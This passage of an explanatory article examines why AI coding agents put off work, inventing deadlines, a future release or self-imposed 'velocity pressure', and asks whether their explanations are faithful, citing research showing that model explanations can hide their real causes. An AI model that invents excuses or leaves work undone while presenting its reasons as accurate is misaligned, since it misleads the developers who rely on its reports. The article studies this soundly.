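Users had been telling GPT-4 that they were blind, had no hands or would tip $2,000 for complete code. Adding these emotional appeals lowered the score in both formats. This is some evidence, at least for GPT-4 Turbo, that the model wasn't weighing effort against reward as a contractor might, since a promised tip would be most likely to help if it were.

Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the January 2024 update, which was supposed to reduce laziness, scored worse than the previous version on the same tasks with unified diffs. OpenAI may have reduced laziness on other work, but a developer's announcement is no substitute for a test. The benchmark also measured single answers from old models that didn't control their own working loop as today's agents do, so it provides evidence about placeholders but not about when an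 agent ends its run.

### What agents say when someone asks why

The O'Reilly developer also asked his agent what had gone wrong. It listed five root causes, including "velocity pressure", which it called "self-imposed" because there was no deadline. When Greenblatt questioned his agent about its invented time constraints, it said that it had been looking for an excuse to exit and agreed that this was bad behaviour.

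A model can write a convincing explanation without any access to the real cause, so these statements may not be the confessions they sound like. Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. This pushed the models towards A on the next question, even when it was wrong. The models' explanations defended A on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern.

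A later paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model worked out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths, then combined them. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. An agent that blames "pressure" could likewise be repeating an explanation learned from programmers, who often write that they cut corners under pressure.

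Models may have some access to their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the planted concept about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but noticing a planted concept is very different from knowing why training made a particular decision likely.

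Greenblatt doubts that Opus 4.5 had enough introspective access to make its answer much more informative than another AI's reading of the transcript. The question can also shape the answer, because "why did you keep putting this off?" assumes that the agent did, and the agent may agree to be polite. One could check for this by asking the same question about sessions in which the agent had finished everything. If it also said it had been looking for an excuse in those sessions, the admission would not be evidence of why it puts work off.

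As a precaution, the O'Reilly developer told his agent to label each claim as either something it could see in the transcript or a guess about its reasons. He also offered his own theory, that the agent was paying too much attention to the end of a long conversation, and asked it to object if he was wrong. The agent objected that it had found no evidence of that effect. This shows that it wasn't simply agreeing with him, but it doesn't show that its own explanation was right.

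He then gave the transcript to a new Claude chat, which proposed a broader explanation, "continuation pressure", meaning that every reply left another action waiting. Soto read about the same incidents and concluded that the agent couldn't leave items open. These explanations overlap but give different causes for the behaviour, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to decide between them.

Changing the supposed cause would be a better test. If a deadline were causing the deferrals, they should have stopped once the agent knew there wasn't one, but they continued. The agent's claim that the pressure was self-imposed is consistent with this result, but it makes the explanation almost impossible to test.

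The developer could check some of the agent's other statements more easily. It wrote that it had invented a future release, and he could confirm that he had never planned one. It also wrote that its replies followed the signals in his previous message, so a "yes" led it to act and a "no" led it to analyse what was wrong. He could test this by continuing saved sessions from the same point, some with an approving message and others with a neutral one, and counting how often the agent postponed work after each.
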